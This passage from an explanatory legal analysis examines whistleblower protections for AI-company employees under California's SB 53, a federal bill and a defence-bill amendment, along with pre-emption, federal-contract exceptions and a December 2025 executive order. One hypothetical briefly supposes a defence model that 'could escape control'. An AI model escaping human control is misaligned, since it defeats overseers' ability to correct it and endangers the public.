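They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under section 1102.5.

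**Confidentiality agreements.** The bill would make an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it would not punish a company for asking her to sign one. SB 53 is stronger here because it forbids companies to make contracts that prevent protected reports. US securities rules go further and forbid any action to impede a report to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues describe an $18 million penalty under those rules in fiscal year 2024.

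In the same month, AIWI released two publications, both co-written by Koch, with conflicting recommendations on protecting whistleblowers who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when official channels fail or danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch recommend against such a clause because it would have no precedent in the US, though the new Illinois clause may provide one.

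### What happened to the defence-bill amendment?

The federal bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The Senate's version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), came out of committee on 15 June. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists an amendment to it with Coons as a co-sponsor, which may be this one. The Senate ordered that amendment "to lie on the table", which at that stage means only that a senator has filed it and may ask for a vote later, not that the Senate has rejected it.

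The House passed its own defence bill in July. In *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the American Subcontractors Association expected the Senate to take up its version in the autumn and a vote on a compromise to come only after the November elections. The whistleblower amendment does not seem to have become law by early December, and there is no clear sign that the Senate voted on it.

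A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues see it as a step forward but consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

### How can federal law override a state law?

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law can displace a state law on the same subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption. It can happen in three main ways:

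- Congress states that a federal law replaces state laws of a certain kind.
- A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
- Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, so opponents of SB 53 have little basis for using the second and third routes. The most likely threat is a new federal law that expressly overrides state rules. In 2025, Obernolte led an attempt to pre-empt state AI laws through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

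SB 53 does not apply "to the extent" that federal law pre-empts it. That would be true without this clause, but the California Legislature used it to tell courts to set aside no more of the act than they must. Another clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. If a company chose that option and then broke the federal rule, it would violate the transparency chapter, and an employee could report it.

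SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not pass stricter rules of its own.

### Work for the federal government

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. This exception covers both the transparency and whistleblower chapters.

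Suppose a company builds a model for the Department of Defense under a contract that requires it to stop its staff from discussing the model with anyone except colleagues and the department. An engineer thinks the model could escape control and wants to warn California's Attorney General. SB 53 would normally forbid the company to silence her, but the federal contract requires the company to do so, and that requirement would probably override SB 53.

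She would still be protected if she told her manager or the department, because the contract allows both. The exception also would not affect her reports about the company's other models. The word "strictly" suggests that a company could not rely on a general confidentiality promise to the government if it could keep that promise and still allow the report.

The company would have a harder time using the exception to justify firing her. A contract that requires a company to keep information secret doesn't necessarily require it to fire an employee who discloses that information. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has a clearer rule, which does not count an employer's action as retaliation if the federal government specifically requested it.

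The engineer may also have federal protection. Gitau and colleagues point to a law that protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. It covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but state officials are not among the recipients it lists.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as a series of directives, including potential lawsuits against states, aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws.

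An executive order directs the federal government and cannot repeal a California statute. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue California, but the department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution. It might argue, for example, that the act places too great a burden on trade between states. Until a judge agreed, companies would have to keep obeying the act.

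New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which suggests the order had not already displaced them. New York completed its amendments that month, and Illinois passed a stricter law in the summer. Cooley advised companies that the California and New York laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. Neither Congress nor the courts seem to have overridden SB 53 by early December.

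The newest proposals in Congress are less of a threat to state laws. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI but would not override stronger state laws.

### Which chapter is more exposed?

The transparency chapter is probably more vulnerable to challenge than the whistleblower chapter. It requires companies to publish documents about their models, a kind of burden that supporters of a single national standard want to remove. A company could also argue that these duties violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. A ban on punishing employees does not raise that problem in the same way, and states have long regulated how employers treat workers.

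Whistleblower protections also have more political support. Bullock and Arnold point out that Obernolte, who led the effort to pre-empt state AI laws, also sponsored the federal whistleblower bill in the House. They argue that such protections place little burden on companies, which mostly have to refrain from retaliating. SB 53's anonymous channel and notice requirements are somewhat more burdensome, so they may be easier to attack than its ban on retaliation.

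A broadly worded federal law could override the whistleblower chapter. If Congress overrode every state law that regulates frontier AI developers, a company could argue that the chapter was included because it was written only for those developers' employees. Section 1102.5 would be much more likely to survive because it applies to every industry.

The whistleblower chapter would also lose much of its value if federal law overrode the transparency chapter. A company that ignored its own framework would no longer break state law, so an employee could not report that as a violation. She could still report a danger from a catastrophic risk, since the whistleblower chapter defines that term itself. But the transparency chapter contains both the exemption of her report from public-records requests and the Attorney General's duty to publish a yearly summary. A court would have to decide whether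 those provisions could survive without the rest of the chapter.
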